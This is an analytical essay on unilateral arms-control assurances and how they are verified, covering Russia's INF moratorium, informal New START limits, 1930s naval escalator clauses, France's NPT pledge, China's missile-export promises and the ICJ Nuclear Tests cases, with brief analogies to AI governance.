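The United States announced on 1 February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty. The next day Russia said that it would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in Europe or any other region until American missiles of the same kind appeared there. An annex to Bidgood and Revill by Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control specialist, describes what followed. In September 2019 Vladimir Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen states, the European Union and NATO to explain the offer. In October 2020 he proposed mutual inspections. According to Stefanovich, the United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Russia ended it in August 2025.

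A pledge that adopts the wording of a failed agreement also inherits any dispute about what that wording covers. The moratorium used the treaty's range limits, but the treaty had broken down over whether Russia's 9M729 cruise missile fell within them. If Russia's figure for the range was right, it could have built any number of the missiles without breaking its promise. If the Americans were right, Russia already had a banned missile when it made the promise and would have benefited from a freeze.

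The word "deploy" also caused problems. Stefanovich writes that Russia deployed no such missiles on any meaningful scale before mid-2025. Russia fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine in November 2024, but he treats this as a test launch under battle conditions. The missile went on duty in Belarus in December 2025. Russia's neighbours might reasonably care less about the distinction between testing and deploying a missile than about a missile in use that could reach them.

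Stefanovich places the reported use of the banned type of cruise missile in Ukraine after the end of the moratorium. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that images of debris published in early 2026 confirmed Russia's use of the 9M729 and supported reports of earlier use in 2022 as well as 2025. If the 2022 report is correct, Russia was firing the missile halfway through the moratorium, and outsiders did not get firm evidence until more than three years later. Inspections might have shortened that delay, but nobody agreed on any.

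Russia could also decide for itself when its promise had lapsed. During the moratorium, the United States developed and tested missiles in the same range and sent some abroad temporarily, and no commission existed to rule on whether a temporary deployment counted as American missiles appearing in a region.

Stefanovich believes that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He also reports the opposing argument that Russia lacked the technology and factories to deploy the missiles sooner. The dates fit both accounts. Russia put the Oreshnik on duty within five months of ending the moratorium, which is consistent with the promise having held it back. But it had first fired the missile nine months before the moratorium ended. Russia may have kept the promise mostly because its industry could not yet produce a missile to deploy, and dropped it once one was ready.

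### New START without inspections

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Checks on these limits broke down well before the treaty expired. In August 2022 Russia closed its bases to American inspectors. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) reports Moscow's explanation that Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine had blocked flights, visas and payments for Russian inspectors, so only the Americans could still carry out inspections.

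In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. He demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and said future talks would have to include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the numerical limits. Washington took similar countermeasures. It also published its own totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, as HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate* reported, but Russia published none in return.

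The last Russian figure, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The promise was hard to check because adding just two warheads would break it. In January 2025 the US State Department reported high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit during 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times, so it could not certify compliance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American officials reached this judgement using national technical means. They could apparently rule out a large violation, the kind that would matter in a war, but not a small one.

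The United States had converted some submarine missile tubes and bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. The Russian foreign ministry called this illegitimate. According to *The New START Treaty* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the ministry calculated that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. While both governments took part in the treaty, their experts could argue about such conversions in its consultative commission, but a pledge to keep "the limits" leaves each side to apply its own reading of them.

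On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired on 5 February 2026, provided that the United States did the same. Russia would then consider whether to continue. Putin did not offer to resume inspections. Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently gave Moscow no formal answer before the treaty expired.

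The Federation of American Scientists cites a report by the news site Axios that last-minute overnight talks had left open the possibility of keeping to the limits, though neither president had agreed to it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of a podcast on arms control, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump publicly turned the offer down. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), he and his officials wanted talks that included China. China has consistently refused, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called New START a "bad deal".

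Russia maintained its pledge after this refusal. On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that the moratorium would last "only as long as the United States does not exceed the aforementioned limits", as translated in CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Linus Höller of Defense News pointed out that the pledge offers limited reassurance when each side must rely on intelligence to tell whether the other is complying.

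Lavrov's version differs from Putin's offer in two useful ways. It has no end date, so there is less reason to cheat in anticipation of its end. It also depends on the size of American forces rather than on American consent, so the United States can preserve the pledge without promising anything.

### The two arsenals after the treaty

According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia had about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in March 2026. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), from the same series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives about 1,670 for the United States in February. Both totals are over New START's limit of 1,550, but this does not show that either country had broken it, because the series counts bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

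The table sets these estimates beside the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many warheads each country could add to its missiles.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on long-range missiles | 1,596 | 1,370 |
| Weapons at long-range bomber bases | 200 | 300 |
| Possible additions to land-based missiles | 400 | 400 |
| Possible additions to submarine missiles | 200–300 | 400–500 |

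The estimate for Russian missiles alone is 46 warheads above the old limit, but Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia appears to have stayed below it. The two are compatible because nobody can count warheads to within 3 per cent from satellite images and published documents. The researchers expect their estimates to become less reliable the longer Russia goes without releasing data.

A detection lag matters more when the other side can add weapons quickly. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days, while its submarines would take months and its land-based missiles several years. If the United States needed three months to notice a change, Russia could arm all its bombers long before an American response, but only part of its submarine force and very little of its land-based force. New START's limits are therefore easier to enforce from outside on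 land-based missiles than on bombers. But bombers take longer to reach their targets and are easier to watch on their runways, so that weakness is less dangerous than it sounds.

Both governments appeared to be keeping informally to the limits in March 2026, according to Stefanovich. They held no negotiations for the rest of the year. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In October Putin said he was ready to return to talks. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals, and quoted the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject.

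On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that Russia's proposal to keep New START's limits had not taken effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no timetable for it and announced no talks on limiting weapons.

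By then, nine months after expiry, either country had had time to arm its bombers and load extra warheads on some submarines, but not to convert most of its land-based missiles. With no exchange of data, the public had no good way to tell how much of this work, if any, either country had done.

The United States was at least preparing to exceed the limits. According to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the Air Force said it could put more warheads on its 400 land-based missiles if ordered to. It could also restore nuclear weapons to the 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers that no longer carried them. Congress had provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes starting in March 2026. These preparations are consistent with Lavrov's condition, which concerns only whether the United States exceeds the limits.

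The American record gives some reason to doubt that Russia's pledge caused its restraint. The United States rejected the limits, yet in March 2026 it seemed to be observing them about as well as Russia. The Federation of American Scientists explains that both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Both programmes were also running late, and a country struggling to replace its old missiles has practical reasons not to add more warheads to them. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, was due in 2018, and its test in May 2026 was the first known success in four years.

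However, Russia could have raised its deployed total by as much as 60 per cent with warheads and missiles it already had, so delays to new missiles cannot be the whole explanation. It may have held back to avoid provoking an American build-up. In that case, Russia already had the incentive its pledge described. The first few months after expiry are also a poor test, since neither country could have changed much in that time.

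### Whether to accept such an offer

Washington could have accepted Putin's offer, rejected it, or said nothing and stayed within the limits. One argument for accepting is that the United States would have given up little. Throughout the year, it could have kept preparing to add warheads, and if Russia had cheated, it could have armed its bombers within days or weeks. A state that can recover that quickly can tolerate some doubt about its rival's compliance. In 2025, the State Department also had high confidence that Russia was not far over the limit.

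CNA's 2019 study considered a pledge of mutual restraint as one way to manage without New START, but it rated the substitutes for a treaty poorly. Stefanovich thinks Putin's offer was a good opportunity to turn one-sided promises into something more meaningful, perhaps with some verification, and that such promises can buy time for a better agreement. The Federation of American Scientists argues that both countries should avoid large increases even if they reach no arrangement. Otherwise, it expects each country to plan for the worst case and cite the other's additions to justify its own.

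Sceptics doubt that a promise without inspections deserves anything in return. Russia had already stopped inspections under a binding treaty, and it was now asking the United States to rely on its word without a treaty. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee said that Russia "cannot be trusted" and that agreements nobody can enforce only weaken American security. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said after the treaty expired that it had put "unilateral constraints" on the United States, TRT World reported. The National Institute for Public Policy's argument also suggests that if the United States is slow to abandon a limit even when it suspects cheating, a one-year promise could easily last much longer, as the promises about SALT II did.

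These objections have some force against a permanent arrangement, but less against one lasting a single year. The United States could detect a large violation equally well whether or not it accepted the offer, and refusing did not bring back inspections. Washington ended up with the same intelligence and the same Russian promise it would have had by accepting, but Moscow had no American commitment to plan around.

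China is a better reason for refusing, because the problem it poses would remain even if Russia were completely honest. A limit that made sense when the United States faced one large nuclear rival may be too low when it faces two. Officials in both parties have worried about this. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, Joe Biden's senior adviser on arms control, said that the United States might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. In the model, this concern lowers the value of mutual restraint with Russia. If the value falls from 3 to 2, the longest tolerable lag drops from six periods to two, and if it falls to 1, restraint is never worthwhile.

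Staying within the limits without saying so gave Washington most of the benefit of Russian restraint and left it free to respond to China. But if the United States goes over 1,550 warheads to deter China, the condition in Lavrov's pledge fails just as it would if the weapons were meant for Russia. The two governments have no commission in which to explain the difference, so Moscow would have to judge the purpose of the increase from satellite images and American statements.

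## Assurances from states that stay outside an agreement

Russia and the United States both belonged to New START, so each knew what the treaty's limits required while it was in force. A different problem arises when a state outside a working agreement says it will follow the rules too. The members have to decide whether to keep limits that the outsider could abandon at any time.

A state may prefer to make a promise without joining an agreement because it can then change its policy at any time, whereas a member usually has to give notice before leaving. The state also avoids inspection and still earns some of the goodwill that members do, which may appeal equally to a company that declines to sign an AI code.

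Some states stay outside an agreement because they object to its terms. Japan left the naval talks of 1935–36 because Britain and the United States would not grant it a fleet as large as theirs. France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the treaty confirmed the superpowers' advantage without disarming them. Others want to join but cannot. China applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, and the members did not admit it. A state's absence is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but it leaves the members with less evidence for judging its assurances.

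### Why outsiders do well

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), studies a similar problem in environmental treaties. It starts from the fact that no third party can enforce these treaties, so countries will join and stay only if doing so is in their own interest.

Suppose there are ten states, and each state's restraint is worth 1 to every state, including itself. A state gives up 3.5 by showing restraint, so no state would do so alone. A group that decides jointly counts the benefit to all its members, so restraint becomes worthwhile once the group has four members. Each member then gains 4 − 3.5, or 0.5.

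If one of the four leaves, the other three will give up restraint, because 3 is less than 3.5. The state that left ends up with nothing, so it is better off staying. In a group of five, each member gets 1.5, but a state that leaves gets 4, because the remaining four will carry on without it. So the agreement settles at four members, no matter how many states there are.

| Number of states | Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Share of the possible gain achieved |
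|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4% |

Barrett's own models are more elaborate but lead to a similar conclusion. He found that such agreements can do little to help when many countries share the resource.

In this example, an outsider that kept a promise of restraint would give up 3.5 and gain only 1. The members should ask what else it has to gain. It may want trade, respectability or relief from sanctions, and it is likely to keep the promise only as long as it gets what it wants.

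In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Members could restrict trade with countries that stay out, but he warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers to break the problem into separate, linked agreements.

### How outsiders limit what members will accept

An outsider to an arms treaty can do more harm than an outsider to a climate treaty, because its weapons may threaten the members directly. If two members each need at least as many missiles as the outsider, and the outsider might have 300, they can't agree on a ceiling of 200. A believable assurance that the outsider will stop at 200 would let them agree on that ceiling. But if the outsider can withdraw its assurance without notice, the members will want to keep the factories to build more missiles.

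Suppose each member gets 3 from the treaty if the outsider stays within its limits, loses 5 if the outsider exceeds them while the members comply, and gets 1 without the treaty. The treaty is then worth joining only if the outsider is at least 75 per cent likely to stay within the limits.

If a release clause lets members drop the limits as soon as the outsider exceeds them, they get 1 in the bad case and 3 in the good one, so the treaty is worth joining however little they trust the outsider. Any delay in their release brings back part of the problem. If members would spend a tenth of the treaty's life bound by limits that the outsider has already broken, joining is worthwhile only if there is at least a 23 per cent chance that the outsider will hold back. If they would spend half the treaty's life that way, the chance must be at least 60 per cent.

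The naval treaties of the 1930s contained such provisions, known as escalator clauses. In the London treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. The clause therefore let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that warships built by a country outside these limits had materially affected its security. It had to notify the other two, which could then increase their own tonnage in proportion.

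Members applied the clause loosely. In 1936 Japan invoked it to keep old submarines beyond the agreed tonnage. According to records published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials did not question Japan's right to decide alone what its security required, and they welcomed the step because it settled an awkward question about ageing vessels.

Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons but dropped the limits on total fleet size. Its escalator clause was stricter about evidence, applying if a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits on size or guns. The members then had to consult for three months and try to keep any departure from the limits small.

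The treaty was already weaker because Japan had not signed it. The members wanted to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if Japan agreed. According to the Office of the Historian, Britain prepared in 1937 to ask Japan for an assurance on guns and a promise to do nothing that would lead other powers to use the escalator clause and bring down the whole system. Japan refused, and the members' limit rose to 16 inches.

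### The 1938 request to Japan

By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships well above 35,000 tons. In Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates, a member asks about ships of 43,000 tons, while Time magazine mentioned 46,000.

On 5 February Britain, France and the United States sent Japan similar notes. They asked for an assurance that Japan was not building ships beyond the treaty's limits and would not do so without telling them first. If they had no answer by 20 February, they would assume Japan was building such ships. They also offered to discuss new limits if Japan would say what it was building. A New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, called the British note "virtually an ultimatum".

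Japan replied on 12 February. Two days later, according to Hansard, Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the Japanese government regretted it could not provide the information and assurances. It argued that exchanging details of ships would not bring fair disarmament unless the powers also limited the size of their fleets. It saw no logic in treating its silence as proof that it was building oversized ships.

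Japan's argument had some merit, because a refusal exposes an exploiting state only if trustworthy states would always make the promise. Suppose Washington put the chance that Japan was building oversized ships at 60 per cent, and thought Japan was 90 per cent likely to refuse if it was building them and 80 per cent likely if it wasn't. The refusal should then have raised that estimate only to 63 per cent. Japan had insisted for years on naval parity or no limits, so it would probably have refused whether or not it was building the ships.

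The three governments knew their evidence was weak. According to the Office of the Historian, a French diplomat told the British and Americans that his government had not been able to confirm that Japan was building such ships. He also warned of grave consequences for his country if the treaty collapsed and France had to build bigger ships.

On 8 March the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, cabled the embassy in London. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation, and saw serious objections to using the clause that required a violation. But he argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. President Roosevelt approved the telegram.

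Hull's argument holds whatever the refusal showed about Japanese shipyards. Battleships take several years to build, so if the United States waited for proof and the reports were true, it would have nothing to match the new ships when they entered service. If it prepared larger designs and the reports were false, it would have wasted money and damaged the treaty. A government that fears the first mistake much more than the second may reasonably act when it thinks the reports are 60 per cent likely to be true.

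The Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Britain and the United States had invoked the escalator clause at the end of March and that Japan did not intend to reply. On 30 June the three members signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being.

Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported the Japanese navy's regret at the American decision. According to a Japanese news agency, Japan would have to build bigger ships if other countries exceeded 35,000 tons. Japan had already laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the notes arrived. The finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The suspicion was correct, but the rumoured tonnage and the new limit were both more than a quarter below the ship's actual tonnage.

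The escalator clause freed two members from a limit that an outsider was breaking, within eight weeks of their asking and more than three years before the *Yamato* entered service. But it gave them no way to learn how large a ship they had to match.

### Declared and actual tonnage

Japan gave no assurance about the size of its ships. Germany and Italy did, and many of their figures were false.

The Washington treaty of 1922, which expired at the end of 1936, limited Italy's battleships to 35,000 tons and its cruisers to 10,000. Italy stayed out of the second London treaty until December 1938. Germany never joined that treaty, but it accepted the same limits on ship size in agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937, and the second agreement required it to supply details of its ships. These are the approximate figures that naval historians now give, in tons of standard displacement, which excludes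 fuel.

| Ships | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian *Zara*-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% |
| Italian *Littorio*-class battleships | 35,000 | 40,000–41,000 | 14–17% |
| German *Admiral Hipper*-class cruisers | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| German *Scharnhorst*-class battleships | 26,000 | 32,000 | 23% |
| German battleship *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

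Designers may miss a target by a few hundred tons, but hardly by 4,000 on a ship of 10,000.

Outsiders could count ships but not weigh them, so Coe and Vaynman's argument that spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship applies better to limits on numbers than to limits on tonnage. An extra 6,000 tons would make a ship the size of the *Bismarck* float only about a metre deeper. Britain learned that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was overweight largely by luck, after an explosion forced the ship into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936.

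Britain designed its *King George V* class to the 35,000-ton limit in these years. The escalator clause later released it from that limit because of Japan's refusal, not because of the German or Italian ships. According to the newspaper report on the Japanese navy's regret, France announced in April 1938 that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went over. Germany and Italy were already building ships of about 41,000 tons at the time.

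The two countries that gave false figures therefore benefited more from the treaty system than Japan, which refused to answer. Japan lost the benefit of British and American naval restraint within weeks of refusing, whereas Germany's declarations helped to keep Britain within the limits for longer. If members release themselves from the limits when an outsider refuses to give a figure, but accept any figure it does give, an outsider that is exceeding the limits has a good reason to give a false one.

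Membership also made little difference, because without inspectors a member's declared tonnage was as hard to check as an outsider's. Italy laid down the *Zara*-class cruisers and the first two *Littorio*-class battleships while it was still bound by the Washington treaty.

### France and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France gave a more successful assurance. In June 1968, as the UN General Assembly prepared to endorse the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the French representative said that France would not sign it but would behave in future exactly as the states that signed. France joined the treaty in August 1992.

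Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so it would have joined as a nuclear-weapon state, with no duty to admit inspectors. Its main obligations would have been not to help other states get the bomb, to export nuclear material and equipment only under the agency's safeguards, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. France therefore avoided much less scrutiny by staying outside the treaty than a state without nuclear weapons would have.

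France's exports were the hardest test of the promise. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The American government feared that the plants would help their buyers make bombs, and it pressed for both sales to stop. South Korea gave up its purchase in 1976, and France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978. In the same period France also sold Iraq a research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981.

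France had promised to behave like the treaty's members, and none of these sales clearly broke that promise. All of them came with safeguards, as the treaty required, and the treaty did not forbid exporting plutonium plants. The members behaved much as France did. West Germany, which joined in 1975, agreed that year to sell Brazil both enrichment and plutonium technology.

This is a weakness of any promise to act "like a party", because it holds the outsider to what the members actually do, including practices that other states would like to change. But the outsider's conduct may also improve along with theirs. France helped to found the group of nuclear suppliers that began meeting in London in 1975, and in December 1976 it announced that it would sell no more plutonium plants. It also made a voluntary agreement, in force from 1981, that let the agency inspect some of its civilian material.

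Outsiders could check much of this because the evidence lay in other countries. The agency had inspectors at the reactors that France sold, and rival exporters watched French contracts closely. France also had a strong interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. It would probably have followed the same policy without the promise, which makes the promise more credible but suggests that it achieved little.

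### China and the missile guidelines

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when seven Western powers agreed on guidelines for their exports. The strictest rules apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors.

China promised to follow the guidelines from outside as part of a bargain. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. In November China told Secretary of State James Baker that it would observe the guidelines if the United States lifted the sanctions. China confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month.

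The two governments soon disagreed about what China had promised. China advertised its M-11 missile as having a range of just under 300 kilometres with a payload of about 800 kilograms, so it could argue that the missile fell below the limit. The Americans answered that the missile would fly farther than 300 kilometres if its payload were cut to 500 kilograms. It was also unclear whether China had accepted the regime's long list of controlled parts or members' later changes to the guidelines.

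In August 1993 the United States again imposed sanctions over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise and said that it might have to reconsider the promise. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles that were "inherently" capable of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, whatever payload the maker advertised, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

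Disputes continued over parts and know-how, which are easier to hide than whole missiles. American intelligence agencies also believed that Pakistan had received complete M-11s in late 1992, but for years the US government avoided a formal finding, which would have required heavier sanctions. In November 2000 the United States announced that Chinese organisations had helped the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran. It waived the penalties because China had promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export rules. Less than a year later, the United States imposed sanctions on another Chinese company for sales to Pakistan. China published its rules in August 2002.

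On one reading, China exchanged the same promise for sanctions relief three times. An exploiting state would keep repeating a promise if it gave up nothing by making it and gained relief each time, and Washington's reluctance to make formal findings reduced the penalty for breaking it. This is a strong objection to rewarding a state for an assurance before it has complied.

But each version was harder to evade than the last. The first promise referred to somebody else's guidelines, the second closed the gap over missile range, and the third led to a published list that foreign governments could compare with actual shipments. American complaints in the later 1990s were mostly about technology and components, not complete missiles, which suggests that the promise had some effect where its terms were clear. Through ten years of accusations and sanctions, Washington and Beijing were negotiating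 the definitions that members of an agreement settle before they sign, and Pakistan built its missile force during that time.

The threat of sanctions also gave the United States some ability to enforce participation, as Barrett recommends. It worked better for getting promises from China than for making China keep them, partly because a president who wanted good relations with Beijing had reasons not to carry out the threat.

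### The Nuclear Tests cases

China made its promise as a matter of policy, and no court has ruled on whether it was legally bound. A court did rule on France's promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and that judgment is the main reason lawyers take unilateral declarations seriously.

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in every year but one from 1966 to 1972. Australia and New Zealand complained of radioactive fallout, and each brought a case against France on 9 May 1973. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) records that France wrote to the Court a week later, calling it "manifestly not competent" and asking it to remove the case from its list. France then appointed no representative, filed no pleadings and attended no hearings.

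In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. France carried out another series that summer and one more in 1974. Australia called this a clear and deliberate breach of the order.

Meanwhile, French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests were ending. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. France also told New Zealand in a note that the summer's tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". At a press conference on 25 July, the president said he had made it clear that this round would be the last. The foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September that France had taken steps to test underground the next year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there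 would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he confirmed, when somebody pointed it out, that he had omitted the phrase "in the normal course of events".

Australia was not satisfied. Its attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Australian Senate that there was a basic distinction between saying tests would move underground and giving an assurance that none would take place in the atmosphere. In his view, France had kept its right to resume atmospheric tests.

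The Court disagreed by nine votes to six. It reasoned that a state can legally bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to do so. No other state has to accept the declaration, reply to it or give anything in return. The form doesn't matter, so a remark at a press conference can be as binding as a signed note. Such declarations are binding because of good faith, as treaties are, since other states are entitled to trust what a government says publicly.

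The Court then read the French statements as a whole, giving most weight to the president's. France had told the world that the 1974 tests would be the last, and it had to assume that other states would rely on that statement. The defence minister's answer in October showed that the qualification about the normal course of events no longer applied. The Court added that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider.

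The Court concluded that Australia had got what it wanted, because Australia had repeatedly asked for an assurance that the tests would stop and France was now legally obliged to stop them. Since no dispute remained, the Court never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was lawful.

### The dissent, and the attempt to reopen the case

Four of the six dissenting judges argued in a joint opinion that the majority had misread the claim. Australia had asked the Court to declare that atmospheric tests broke international law, and a French promise to stop them did not settle whether they were illegal. A ruling on the law would have protected Australia even if France had later found a reason to withdraw its promise.

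The Australian judge, Garfield Barwick, objected that the Court had not heard argument on the point that decided the case. The majority admitted that it could have reopened the hearings but thought this would serve no useful purpose. Federico de Castro, the remaining dissenter, saw no evidence that France had wanted to accept an obligation as binding as a treaty.

De Castro's doubt is hard to dismiss, because France had rejected the Court's authority, ignored its interim order and always maintained that its tests were legal. Yet the majority inferred from a series of political statements that France had meant to bind itself legally to the whole world. The ruling may also discourage clear assurances, because a minister who knows that a plain sentence can become a legal obligation may choose a vague one. During the International Law Commission's later work on the subject, the United Nations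 recorded one view that states should be able to speak without worrying about taking on legal commitments.

The Court said the applicant could ask it to examine the situation again if "the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand used this provision in its parallel case.

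The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) records both sides' arguments. New Zealand said that its complaint had always concerned radioactive contamination from nuclear tests of any kind. In 1974 France tested only in the atmosphere, so its promise to stop atmospheric tests had seemed to settle the dispute. Scientific evidence now suggested that underground tests could also contaminate the sea, and New Zealand argued that the Court would not have treated the dispute as resolved if it had known this. France replied that both the case and its promise had concerned only atmospheric tests.

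The Court dismissed the request on 22 September because it did not fall within the provision for reopening the case, according to the United Nations' summary of the order (1995). Only a return to atmospheric testing would have affected the basis of the judgment. The Court therefore also dismissed the applications of Australia and four Pacific island states to join the case. France had carried out the first of the new tests on 5 September, and it stopped after the sixth in January 1996.

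France has kept its 1974 promise as worded. New Zealand may have erred by seeking an assurance about the method of testing when its concern was contamination. Courts interpret unilateral promises narrowly, so a state that will depend on one should ask for wording that covers the harm it fears.

### Taking back a binding declaration

The International Law Commission, which drew on these judgments for its 2006 principles, observed that several statements with the same general thrust may together bind a state even if none would alone. It also considered how other states react to a declaration, which gives those states a reason to put their reliance on record.

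A government may find it hard to disown such a promise by citing its own law. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note recognising Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later declared void under Colombian law because he had no authority to send it, but Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally.

The Commission's rule on revocation forbids only arbitrary withdrawal or amendment. It lists three considerations and leaves the list open.

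1. The declaration may contain its own terms for ending it. Lavrov's pledge to observe New START's limits "only as long as" the United States does so is an example. If it is legally binding at all, Russia could end it without acting arbitrarily once the United States exceeded the limits.

2. Other states may have relied on the promise in good faith and would suffer if it ended. A neighbour that had scrapped its own missiles because of the declaration would have a stronger objection than one that had merely welcomed it.

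3. Circumstances may have changed fundamentally. The Commission refers here to the strict limits that treaty law places on this excuse, so an ordinary change of government or a new budget would be unlikely to qualify.

These tests are less useful to a worried neighbour than they look. They help a court decide whether a state was entitled to withdraw its assurance, but by the time the court rules, the state may already have built the weapons. Many states also do not accept the Court's jurisdiction, and while Australia's case against France was under way, France withdrew from the treaty Australia had relied on for jurisdiction.

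### Being bound and being checked

The 1974 judgment created an obligation but no means of checking whether the state complied. Once a state has made a commitment, the Court wrote, "it is not the Court's function to contemplate that it will not comply". Judges have to presume compliance, but defence ministries can't, because they plan for the possibility that the promise is false.

In the deterrence formula used earlier, the chance of detection has to reach *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter a violation, where *G* is the gain from an unnoticed violation and *L* the loss from a discovered one. Legal force can raise *L*, since other states may respond more harshly to a breach of law than to a change of policy. If *G* and *L* are both 2 and legal force raises *L* to 3, the required chance of detection falls from 50 to 40 per cent. But legal force does not raise the actual chance of detection. If that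 chance is only 5 per cent, *L* would have to be 38, or 19 times the gain, to deter a violation.

Germany had a written agreement with Britain that obliged it to report its battleships' tonnage truthfully, but it expected nobody to weigh them. When France promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, monitoring stations would have detected another explosion there, and France no longer needed one because it could test underground. Australia and New Zealand could have relied on that promise almost as safely if the International Court of Justice had never ruled.

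## When a third party vouches for someone else's compliance

A government that doubts a rival's promise may turn to another state that knows the rival better. That state can vouch that the rival will comply, or serve as a guarantor, promising to act if the rival doesn't. An inspector instead checks for itself whether the rival is complying and reports what it finds.

The government's ally might vouch for its 1,000-missile pledge, a larger power might promise a worried neighbour air defences if the government broke the limit, and an agency might count the missiles. The neighbour has to judge whether the ally would vouch for the pledge even if it expected cheating, and whether the larger power would really send the air defences. An inspector, such as the agency or an outside auditor of an AI company, is useful only if it has access to what it needs to check.

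### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

A biased third party can be a better choice than a neutral one to vouch for someone else's compliance. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) shows why, using a cheap-talk model in which a mediator advises one side in a dispute on whether its opponent will fight if denied a concession.

In Kydd's numerical example, two sides are dividing a prize worth 100, and the listener currently holds 60. If they fight, the listener expects to get 40 of the prize and lose 30 to the war. The opponent's cost of fighting could be anywhere from 0 to 40, and the opponent will fight rather than accept the current division if that cost is below 20. The mediator has private information about the cost, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

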